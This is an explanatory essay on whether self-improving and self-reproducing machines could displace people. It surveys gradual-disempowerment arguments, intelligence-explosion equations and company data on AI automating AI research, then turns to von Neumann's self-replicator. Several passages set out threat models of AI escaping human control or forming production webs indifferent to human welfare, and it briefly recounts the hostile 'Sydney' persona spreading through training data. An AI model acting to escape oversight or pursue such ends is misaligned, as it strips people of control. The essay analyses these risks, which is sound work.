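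As wages fall, people have less power as customers. In the milder outcome, people live well on dividends or state payments, but businesses increasingly serve other AI-run businesses and people have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the harsher outcome, AI-run firms price people out of necessities, as Moravec's robot companies do, or suppliers stop maintaining the infrastructure people need to survive. Either outcome could happen while the companies remain supervised and their AI systems do exactly what their owners asked.

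Governments then have less reason to listen to their citizens. A state that depends on its people for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably content and educated. States funded by oil revenue depend on their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states funded by taxes on AI profits. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, whereas automated forces might not, and automated surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began.

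The argument about culture is less familiar. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, but this limits the damage less if AI systems can preserve and spread ideas without human believers. As an early and mostly harmless example, Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data. Later models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting, so the personality had reproduced with human help, as Butler's machines did.

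People would try to resist being displaced, but a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, the payments replace lost wages but leave citizens reliant on a state that no longer needs them. The companies can still spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion. A country that restricts AI to protect its people's influence may also fall behind one that does not.

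The milder outcome could happen even if machines always needed human help to build other machines. The harsher one comes closer to needing the independent production that Butler worried about. As long as the economy needs people for some essential job, perhaps one that robot hands can't do, those people can earn a wage and threaten to strike. Kulveit and colleagues quote a forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance, on top of other dangers from AI, that people would gradually hand over control and die out as a result. He thought this would most likely happen after automated industries became able to "fully sustain a non-human economy". The figure is a personal judgement, and he lists armed conflict among the causes of death, so even this gradual route might end in violence.

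In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that displacement would begin quietly. He criticizes such accounts for including the feedback that makes matters worse but omitting the feedback that would slow them down. People act on their interpretation of what is happening to them, whether or not it is correct. Customers who believe their bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could produce mass movements, opposing movements and sharply different policies in different countries, well before any machine was capable of taking over. Jedlička calls this kind of social break a "social singularity".

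This brings confrontation back, but between groups of people, as in de Garis's war over whether to build artilects. It is a fair objection to the word "gradual", but Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition, and argue at some length that it would be hard to sustain. They also think people can still intervene, for example by requiring human oversight of important decisions, although they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Timing matters because people have the most power to resist while employers and governments still need them, which is also when the harm is hardest to see.

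### A technology like electricity

Jedlička also objects to the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adjusts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a forecast on rejecting that assumption. They see AI as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, rather than something like a separate species, and think people can keep control of it without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs.

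Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", a misleading name that they have had to explain repeatedly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stresses that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a new method has to pass through several slow stages before it changes much. Narayanan illustrates these stages with programming in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their essay. The invention is large language models, which developers then have to turn into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters use these products to make simple apps, and people adapt their habits only later, perhaps by having software made for each individual. A better model speeds up the first stage but may not speed up the others much.

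Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising and controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work. They consider "superintelligence", as usually described, incoherent, and therefore deny both that self-improvement would make AI advance suddenly and that machines would escape human control and pursue their own interests. They present this future as the median outcome but give no probabilities.

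AI has advanced a great deal since April 2025, but the two have not changed their minds. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the large effects to take decades, because so much has to go right before a more capable system usefully changes the economy. In support, Mounk recalled that in 2017 someone who is now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and told him that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months, yet California still had a housing crisis nine years later. But Mounk also wondered why anyone would call a technology on the scale of electricity normal.

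In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He added that he was not seriously worried about recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor give some of the reasons for this view in *At a glance*, an annotated list of their essays. They hold that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects, and in August 2026 they reported from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

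Two case studies are a small sample, and a finding qualified by "yet" may soon be out of date when systems improve every few months. The proviso about a discontinuity matters more. Good's intelligence explosion would be such a discontinuity, so the framework applies only if it doesn't happen. Judging whether it will happen requires other evidence, such as whether research gets harder faster than machines get better at it.

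Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast concerns what happens after a model exists, so more capable models do not refute it. It would be strong evidence against the forecast if firms and armies quickly handed over important decisions without keeping the means to reverse them. This is also where they disagree most directly with Kulveit and colleagues, who expect any firm that keeps people in charge to be at a competitive disadvantage. Both could be right about different industries. Supervision is worth paying for where an unsupervised system might make expensive mistakes, as in an oil refinery, but firms have good reason to cut it where mistakes cost little and speed is valuable, as in placing advertisements.

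The diffusion argument would be harder to apply to self-reproducing factories. New technology spreads slowly partly because thousands of separate organisations have to buy it, learn to use it and rearrange their work around it. A company whose factories built more factories could expand without waiting for other organisations to do this. On Earth it would still depend on human institutions for land, permits and electricity, but one of the main causes of delay would be gone. A delay of decades also does not rule out the robotic singularity. Moravec set his society of robot companies around 2050, within a few decades of the essay.

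### Faith and metaphor

Other critics think the whole idea is badly founded. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made the most careful case in *Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic*, a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Eden helped to edit. A fideistic belief is one held on faith, without needing reasons. The three writers consider belief in momentous events that nobody has observed and that are distant in time, with the miracles of Christianity as their main examples. They ask whether believers can support such an event by proof from accepted premises or by evidence, and conclude that believers in an intelligence explosion can do neither.

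The chapter is an objection to how confidently people believe in the singularity, mainly to the premise that machine self-improvement will run away, and not a claim that the singularity will never happen. The objection is justified against Good's "unquestionably" and against precise dates that rest on extending a curve. The comparison with miracles is less convincing for the individual premises, because researchers can test parts of them. They can measure how much of an AI research project a program completes, or how many of its own parts a factory makes, and the results can contradict what believers expect.

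Other critics use the religious comparison mainly as ridicule, calling the singularity "the rapture of the nerds". Eden argues that much of this ridicule is aimed at films, and that nearly all serious writers, including the Singularity Institute, reject the *Terminator* story of hostile machines and worry about indifferent ones. He somewhat overstates the agreement, since Buttazzo writes about aggressive machines. Skeptics face suspicion about their motives too. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people wanting it to be true. Wanting or fearing an outcome for bad reasons doesn't make a prediction about it wrong.

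Klein (2026) opens *Intelligence Isn't Power*, a podcast episode with Narayanan, by asking whether we are unleashing a new species on the planet. A critic can answer that machines are artefacts, and that calling them a "species" or "phylum" obscures the role of the people who make them. Buyers decide which designs survive. Engineers can copy ideas from any machine, so designs do not pass only from parent to offspring as genes do in animals. Owners decide what a machine is for and can scrap it, and without maintenance it soon stops working. If all this is true, a "machine phylum" has no interests of its own, which is the critic's main point. It also gives reason to doubt that machines would reproduce without people.

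But the causal claim behind a metaphor can be right even if the metaphor is wrong. Suppose automated mines supply automated smelters, the smelters supply automated factories, and the factories build and repair the equipment for all three. If the power stations ran in the same way, production would continue even if every person left. Whether such a system counts as a species doesn't affect whether it could exist or what it would do to the land around it. Kulveit and colleagues quote an example from Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which nothing resembles an organism. Automated companies trade more and more with one another because those deals are faster, until they form a closed "production web" that has "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being".

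Robots' lack of genes also does little to support the critic's argument. Chaisson describes technological change as mostly Lamarckian, meaning that improvements acquired in use pass directly to the next generation. He points out that this makes it much faster than biological evolution.

The critic's best remaining argument is that a production web without workers may still have an owner, and may still stop when the owner tells it to. But ownership protects people only while the owner can understand the system, give it orders and have them enforced. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes fast. The English landed aristocracy, for example, began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs, without anyone having to take their land.

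The critic is also right that biological language can be used in place of evidence. Moravec's South American marsupials and Buttazzo's hungry animals make conflict seem natural, because animals inherit a drive to survive from ancestors that reproduced successfully. A self-sustaining set of factories would not have such a drive merely because it kept running. The drive would have to come from its designers, its own redesign or selection among its copies.

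## Does machine self-improvement run away?

In his argument for an intelligence explosion, Good assumed that improvements would not become much harder to make. Philosophers and economists have since examined that assumption, and AI companies published relevant figures in 2026.

### Chalmers's three steps

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's few sentences into an argument with separate premises. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one with greater than human intelligence, and "AI++" for one that is far more intelligent still. He argues:

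1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to design others, such as a natural disaster or a lack of motivation. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades or years. These timescales are much longer than Will Wright's, in which a generation might take a few hours.

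Chalmers supports the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, which *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*, an Alignment Forum entry, summarizes. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Programming looks extendible because all known software seems improvable. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it doesn't look extendible because nobody knows how to improve it to get geniuses. If the first human-level machine is a program, its makers should be able to improve their method and produce more intelligent machines.

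The third premise repeats the step, as Good had done. For repetition to keep producing substantial gains, an increase in intelligence has to bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers thought it probably would. He pointed out that the gap between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing's work led to the computer. But this example supports the claim only for human levels of intelligence, and the argument requires it to hold at every higher level.

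Even if every machine designs a better one, whether self-improvement runs away depends on how the size of the improvements changes from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, after 50 generations the newest machine is about 117 times as capable as the first. If the first improvement is 10% but each later one is half as large as the one before, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% more capable than the first.

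### An equation for the loop

To find out which case applies, researchers usually start from a single equation. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it as:

*dA*/*dt* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is the machines' capability, *dA*/*dt* is how much it rises per year, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. If *r* is 1, doubling the capability doubles the yearly gain, so percentage growth stays constant and capability grows exponentially. If *r* is below 1, percentage growth falls as capability rises. If *r* is above 1, percentage growth keeps increasing, and *A* reaches infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

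Starting with *A* = 1 and *k* = 1 a year, the equation gives these values:

| Years | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The three cases are hard to tell apart after one year, especially with a rough measure of capability, but after five years they are very different.

The value of *r* depends on how research works. Economists often use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

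*dA*/*dt* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent *β* allows for ideas getting harder to find. If it is also 0.5, then once a technology is four times as good, the same team needs twice as long to improve it by another 1%. Percentage growth therefore fades if the number of researchers stays fixed. Jones argues that technology has kept growing exponentially because the number of people has grown too.

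AI changes the model because the researchers can be machines. If *A* measures how efficiently an AI system turns computing power into research, doubling *A* doubles the number of digital researchers that can run on the same chips, and their work raises *A* further. When Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation, *A* gets the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*. This exceeds 1 whenever *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, whenever the extra researchers more than make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

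Ord notes that this is really a labour explosion, because the digital researchers grow in number but not in intelligence. He thinks the model may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, but nobody has yet modelled that properly.

Papers on the subject use *r* for two different quantities. Ord's *r* is 1 + *λ* − *β*, the exponent in the first equation. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who have written much of the recent work on the feedback loop, define *r* as *λ*/*β*, as does *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote. Both quantities equal 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but elsewhere they can differ a lot. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.3, Ord's *r* is 1.3 and the other is 2. Putting 2 into the first equation, with *A* and *k* at 1, would give a singularity after one year instead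 of a little over three.

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the *λ*/*β* test in plain words: does doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, at least double the quality of the algorithms?

Chan and colleagues take their answer from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *λ*/*β* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean that self-improvement does run away. But the uncertainty is large, with the widest 90% interval running from 0.38 to 2.7 and only one of the three intervals lying entirely above 1.

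The central estimates average 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. With these values, if AI took over all the research and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If doublings take four and a half months today, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The 1.40 looks odd because duplicated work should keep *λ* at 1 or below. A higher value implies that twice as many researchers get more than twice as much done. One possible reason, which Chan and colleagues point out as a problem, is that computing power grew very quickly during the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. If *λ* were 1 and *β* stayed at 1.01, the ratio would be 0.99, just below the threshold for an explosion. This correction is crude, because changing one estimate would normally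 change the other. There are also errors in the opposite direction. For example, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training. Still, the correction shows that a small change in the estimates can make the difference between a tenfold speed-up and none.

### Why a singularity needs ever shorter generations

If the ever-shorter doublings in that calculation continued forever, capability would become infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues say the model breaks down before this point, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Ord doesn't know of anyone in the field who expects capability to actually become infinite.

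Ord shows that even in the idealised mathematics, a singularity is harder to reach than most recent models imply. The first equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain in capability immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a machine has to finish designing and training its successor, or at least some useful part of it, before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

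A singularity, meaning infinite capability by a given date, cannot happen if the generation time is fixed. Only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount of capability, however fast those amounts grow. A singularity would take infinitely many generations before that date, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero.

The time each pass takes must also shrink fast enough. If successive passes take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is never a singularity. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total time is two years, and adding the same amount of improvement each time is enough to pass every finite level by the end of the second year.

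Ord illustrates this with a 1985 example from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Computing speeds had been doubling about every two years, and Solomonoff supposed that AI could do the research needed to continue the doublings. Once computers were twice as fast, the digital researchers running on them would also work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. The doublings would take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years in total, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

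Suppose each generation takes at least three months, perhaps because a chip factory needs that long to switch to a new design. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes three months. Computers are then 16 times as fast after 45 months and 32 times as fast after four years, when Solomonoff's series reaches infinity. A year later they are 512 times as fast. This is ordinary exponential growth, although speed increases sixteenfold each year. A minimum of one week, or even one second, would also rule out the singularity.

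It seems very likely that each round of self-improvement has some minimum length. Chan and colleagues report that the training run of a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding ways to train faster, but nobody knows how much these methods can help. Ord points out that improvement loops vary enormously in length. An AI system might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, whereas designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system better at research, so they would probably run out of useful changes early.

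He therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if there is one, to go through phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generation times cannot fall further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Eventually it levels off as the room for improvement runs out.

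The phase of accelerating growth could easily mislead observers. If a measure of capability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would be finite on every future date, but many people would see a singularity coming.

### Fast growth without a singularity

As Ord emphasizes, none of this makes self-improving AI safe. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Companies would have far less time to test each system before building the next, and a firm a few months ahead of its rivals could gain a lead that once took years.

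In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate a tenfold speed-up by imagining that everything between 1925 and 2025 had happened in ten years. The first atomic bomb would have fallen three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, giving President Kennedy about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI will probably cause a century of technological progress in less than a decade, mainly because the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total.

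The singularity in Ord's sense is therefore a poor test of whether machines could escape human control. A government that needs two years to pass a law would struggle with a sixteenfold yearly increase almost as much as with an infinite one. According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson calculated in March 2025 that automating AI research would most likely fit three years of progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. Even at the lower rate, ten million digital workers would become about 270 million within a year on the same chips, because efficiency has been more than tripling annually.

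### Do the ideas run out first?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the claim's leading philosophical defenders rely on growth assumptions they have not supported. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of the paper, one of his five reasons is that exponential or faster growth over a long period is an extraordinary prediction, which deserves very little credence until there are many excellent reasons for it.

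Another of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Drug and agricultural research have needed more and more money for the same progress, and improvements in computer hardware are slowing. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity matters because it compounds. If research became 10% less productive with each cycle of self-improvement, after 20 cycles it would be about 12% as productive as at the start.

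The history of computer chips is often used to show that ideas get harder to find, but it can also support the case for runaway self-improvement. From 1971 to 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold, according to 80,000 Hours, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. Ideas did get harder to find, since keeping up a steady rate of progress took 18 times the effort. But effort doubled only about four times while computing power doubled about 20 times. If all the extra computing power could have been turned into chip designers, the supply of designers would have grown much faster than the need for them.

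An explosion is possible even if new ideas get harder to find, provided the difficulty doesn't rise faster than the machines' capacity for research. Chan and colleagues note that the chip figures count spending on equipment as well as on people. If only the labour grew, each doubling would yield less, so the chip figures can't settle the question for AI software.

Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is fair when the prediction is of machines thousands of times more intelligent than people, but less compelling when the prediction is milder. *Rebooting the singularity*, which replies to the philosophical critics, defines the singularity hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. Something like Davidson's three years of progress in one would count. Even if Thorstad is right to doubt the strong version, this weaker one could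 still come true, and that would be enough to undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change.

By contrast, the physicist Theodore Modis argues in "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", another chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, that growth in nature follows an S-shaped curve, and that people mistake the lower half of the curve for endless exponential growth. The standard formula for such a curve is *dA*/*dt* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*, where *A* is capability and *K* is its ceiling. When capability is at 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than an exponential, so one can hardly tell from the early part of the curve that growth will level off.

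Ord agrees that growth will level off, and so do most of the people Modis is criticising. But the formula doesn't give a value for *K*, the ceiling. Today's kind of neural network, silicon chips or the available training data might set that ceiling, and it might lie just above human ability or far beyond it. An S-curve that levelled off at a thousand times present capability would look like an explosion to anyone living through the steep part.

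### What the companies' figures show

People can measure whether AI is already speeding up AI research, although AI companies hold most of the data. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, collect the main figures. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also keeps an index of how much of its research and development AI systems carry out with only high-level human supervision. The index rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

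The rise is remarkable, but this kind of index measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. Suppose AI took over 26% of a research project and did it instantly, while people did the rest at their old speed. The project would finish in 74% of the time, so progress would be about 35% faster. To double the pace this way, AI would have to take over half the work. The index also comes from Anthropic, which sells the systems and says it used its own models to rate the work.

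Other company figures come closer to measuring ability. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and its Mythos Preview model did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds the coders useful, but the figure measures how much computing they use, not how much they accomplish. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

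In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to turn such evidence into a single test of whether AI has reached self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it could keep speeding up its own progress with no increase in human researchers or computing power. Tom Cunningham works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and most of his co-authors are economists.

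They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Past data suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling efficiency seems to take about twice the effort. To keep the loop going, the extra 4.5 points must therefore make AI research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

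No study has measured the gain per point, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. It starts from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% a point, well below the threshold. To reach 15% a point, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

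Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, also self-reported. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% a point. On this evidence, the loop was not self-sustaining over that period. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point has probably been rising, because each increase in capability now seems to help researchers more than earlier ones did. Chan and colleagues also conclude that the threshold has not been reached but is probably getting closer, though they rely on the same calculation, so their conclusion is not independent confirmation.

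The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer figure of tenfold a year, which covers every stage of building a model. If nothing else changed, that figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the engineers' 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster recently too, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests, and this would push the threshold back up. The loop seems too weak to sustain itself so far, but the errors are about as large as the gap between the estimate and the threshold.

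In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a key measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These predictions are compatible, because a system could do all the research itself and still go no faster than people did if new ideas had become hard enough to find.

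### Spurts, bottlenecks and robots

Acceleration might also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI is good at improving one part of a process but not another. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only the first. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that step to zero, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until someone found a way to improve the second step. They think such spurts are likely because AI helps most where it can check results easily.

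Computing power may be the most serious bottleneck. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so a million digital researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Experiments may need to grow this much because an idea that works on a small model can fail on a large one. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and might get better at it.

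An explosion could also be narrow. AI research happens on computers and gives quick, clear results, so machines might become superb at it while improving much more slowly elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. This matters for the robotic singularity because a system that makes its own training a hundred times cheaper has not thereby learned to repair a conveyor belt or run a copper mine, where tests take time and mistakes break things. The system might discover a better way of learning that soon closed the gap, but the argument's first premise could come true in software long before it applied to robots.

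### Measurements that would settle it

Much of the disagreement persists because outsiders can't see the relevant numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like AI companies to publish. The most useful items are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is split between people, experiments and running AIs that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies could publish all of these without revealing how their models work.

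Experiments could give more direct answers. A company could randomly assign its teams either the newest model or the previous one and compare how much they achieve. This would measure the gain per point that Cunningham and colleagues had to guess from a survey. The company could also give some teams extra researchers and others extra chips to find out whether computing power is a bottleneck. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers instead how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved little, a huge workforce of digital researchers would achieve little too.

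Ord would add generation times to the list and suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report them. If training a new model still took three months, growth could be very fast, but there would be a limit to its speed. If training time fell to weeks and then days, one of the main limits on growth would be failing.

He also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot prove whether growth will end in a singularity, because that depends on what happens at levels of capability nobody has reached. Less conclusive evidence would be enough for practical purposes. If several successive models each raised research productivity by much less than 15% a point in controlled trials, a runaway in the next few years would look unlikely. If the gain passed that threshold and stayed there, without growth in chips or staff to explain it, Good's explosion would have begun, at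 least in software.

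## How a machine can build a copy of itself

An intelligence explosion in software would still leave machines relying on people to build their hardware. The second premise of the robotic singularity argument requires machines that make working copies of themselves, and until the 1940s nobody had shown that this was possible even in theory. Ordinary manufacturing suggested it wasn't. A lathe is more complicated than the bolts it cuts, and a car factory is more complicated than a car. If machines could only make things simpler than themselves, each generation would be simpler than the last, and soon one would be too simple to build another machine.

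John von Neumann thought that simple machines could only build machines simpler than themselves. Above some minimum number of parts, he argued, a machine could build others as complex as itself, or more so. Taylor and Dorin explain that he cared less about reproduction itself than about getting machines complex enough to solve hard scientific problems. A growing crystal repeats its own structure, but von Neumann wanted machines that could also pass on changes to their descendants.

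### One description, used twice

Von Neumann had a general design by 1948. He started from Alan Turing's universal computer, a machine that can carry out any computation if it has the right instructions on its tape. Turing's machine writes symbols. Von Neumann's machine, the universal constructor, assembles objects out of the same kinds of parts as itself. It has three working units and a tape:

- The *builder* reads a coded description on the tape and builds whatever machine it describes.
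- The *copier* duplicates the tape symbol by symbol, without interpreting it.
- The *controller* runs the builder, then the copier, and puts the duplicate tape into the new machine.
- The *tape* holds the description.

Write M for the three working units together, and d(X) for the description of some machine X. If M has the tape d(X), it builds X and gives it a copy of the tape:

M with d(X) → X with d(X)

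X can be any machine whose parts the builder knows how to handle, so it can be M itself:

M with d(M) → M with d(M)

The parent keeps its own tape, and the offspring has everything it needs to do the same again.

The copier prevents an infinite regress. Without it, the builder would have to make everything in the offspring from the description, including the offspring's own copy of the description, so the description would have to describe itself. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts and its description uses one symbol for each. Describing those 1,000 symbols would take another 1,000, which would also need describing, and so on. No finite description would be long enough, because its length would have to equal itself plus 1,000. Von Neumann's tape only has to describe the builder, copier and controller, because the copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.

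A machine could also copy itself without a stored description, by examining its own body and building what it finds. Richard Laing, who later led a NASA study of self-reproducing factories, worked on the theory of this method. Such a machine might pass on its own wear and damage, since it would have no separate record of its intended design.

Von Neumann's method stores a machine's description on a tape separate from its body, so offspring inherit changes to the tape but not changes to the body. Suppose one symbol on the tape changes so that it specifies a longer arm. The builder gives the offspring a longer arm, and the copier gives it the altered tape, so its own offspring will have longer arms too. But if a machine's arm gets bent in use, the tape stays the same and the offspring have straight arms. A mistake by the builder also disappears after one generation, provided the faulty machine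 can still reproduce.

Many changes to the tape would leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann allowed for this by letting the machine carry extra equipment, E, not needed for reproduction, so that its tape is d(M + E). A random change to the symbols for M will probably break something essential, but a change to the symbols for E might produce a better or new tool, so a machine could have offspring more complex than itself. The physicist Freeman Dyson saw the same arrangement in living things, which became more complex by changing and extending their genetic instructions while keeping the same basic biochemistry. Cells use DNA in the same two ways the machine uses its tape, reading it to make proteins and copying it for the next generation. Von Neumann described this principle several years before biologists worked out how DNA does this.

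### A world with free parts

Von Neumann first pictured his machine in a kind of stockroom, surrounded by loose parts it could pick up. This version was hard to analyse, and Stanislaw Ulam persuaded him to try a simpler one, now known as a cellular automaton, which is an endless grid of squares called cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and at every step all the cells update together by a fixed rule, based on the states of their neighbours. The machine is a pattern of cells, and it builds by sending out signals that turn blank cells into working ones.

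In this world, a machine needs no energy, its parts do not wear out, and it never has to fetch anything, because there is always another blank cell. Von Neumann planned to deal with fuel later and to move on to more lifelike models, but when he died in 1957 he had worked out only the grid version in detail.

Even on the grid, reproduction is slow. Taylor and Dorin put the machine and its tape at about 200,000 cells, far more than a computer of the 1950s could simulate. Programmers completed the first working version in 1995, using slightly different rules. Its machine occupied 6,329 cells and its tape 145,315. Making one copy took 63 billion steps, which would take two years on a computer that performed 1,000 steps a second. Later software reduced this to a few minutes. Most disturbances to the machine's pattern destroy it.

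Von Neumann showed that nothing in logic prevents a machine from copying itself, but not how a physical machine would gather its materials, power itself, repair damage or clear away machines that had stopped working. In *Machines making other machines*, a news article on later experiments, Levine (2005) likewise wrote that theory had found no limit in principle and that the main obstacles seemed to be in the engineering.

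Von Neumann also warned that the choice of parts could make the problem trivial. If the parts are too large and can do too much, he said, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". A robot that clips a finished arm onto a finished body has made another robot, but most of the work was in making the arm and body. If the parts are as small as atoms, the designer gets stuck on problems of chemistry. He recommended using common sense to choose parts somewhere in between. Most physical replicators use large parts.

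### Blocks, trains and cubes

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist interested in how the earliest life might have reproduced, built the simplest physical replicator out of wooden blocks in 1957. The blocks came in two shapes, A and B, which could hook together as A-B or B-A. They sat in a channel too low for them to climb past one another. When Penrose shook the channel, loose blocks bumped together but never linked. If he first put in a linked A-B pair, it tilted the blocks that hit it into the right position, and they formed more A-B pairs. A B-A pair produced only B-A pairs.

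Penrose supplied the blocks, the channel, the starting pair and the shaking. The process could continue as long as there were loose blocks to convert. He later built chains of several units, and photographs of one model show a chain of four, surrounded by four loose units, turning into two identical chains.

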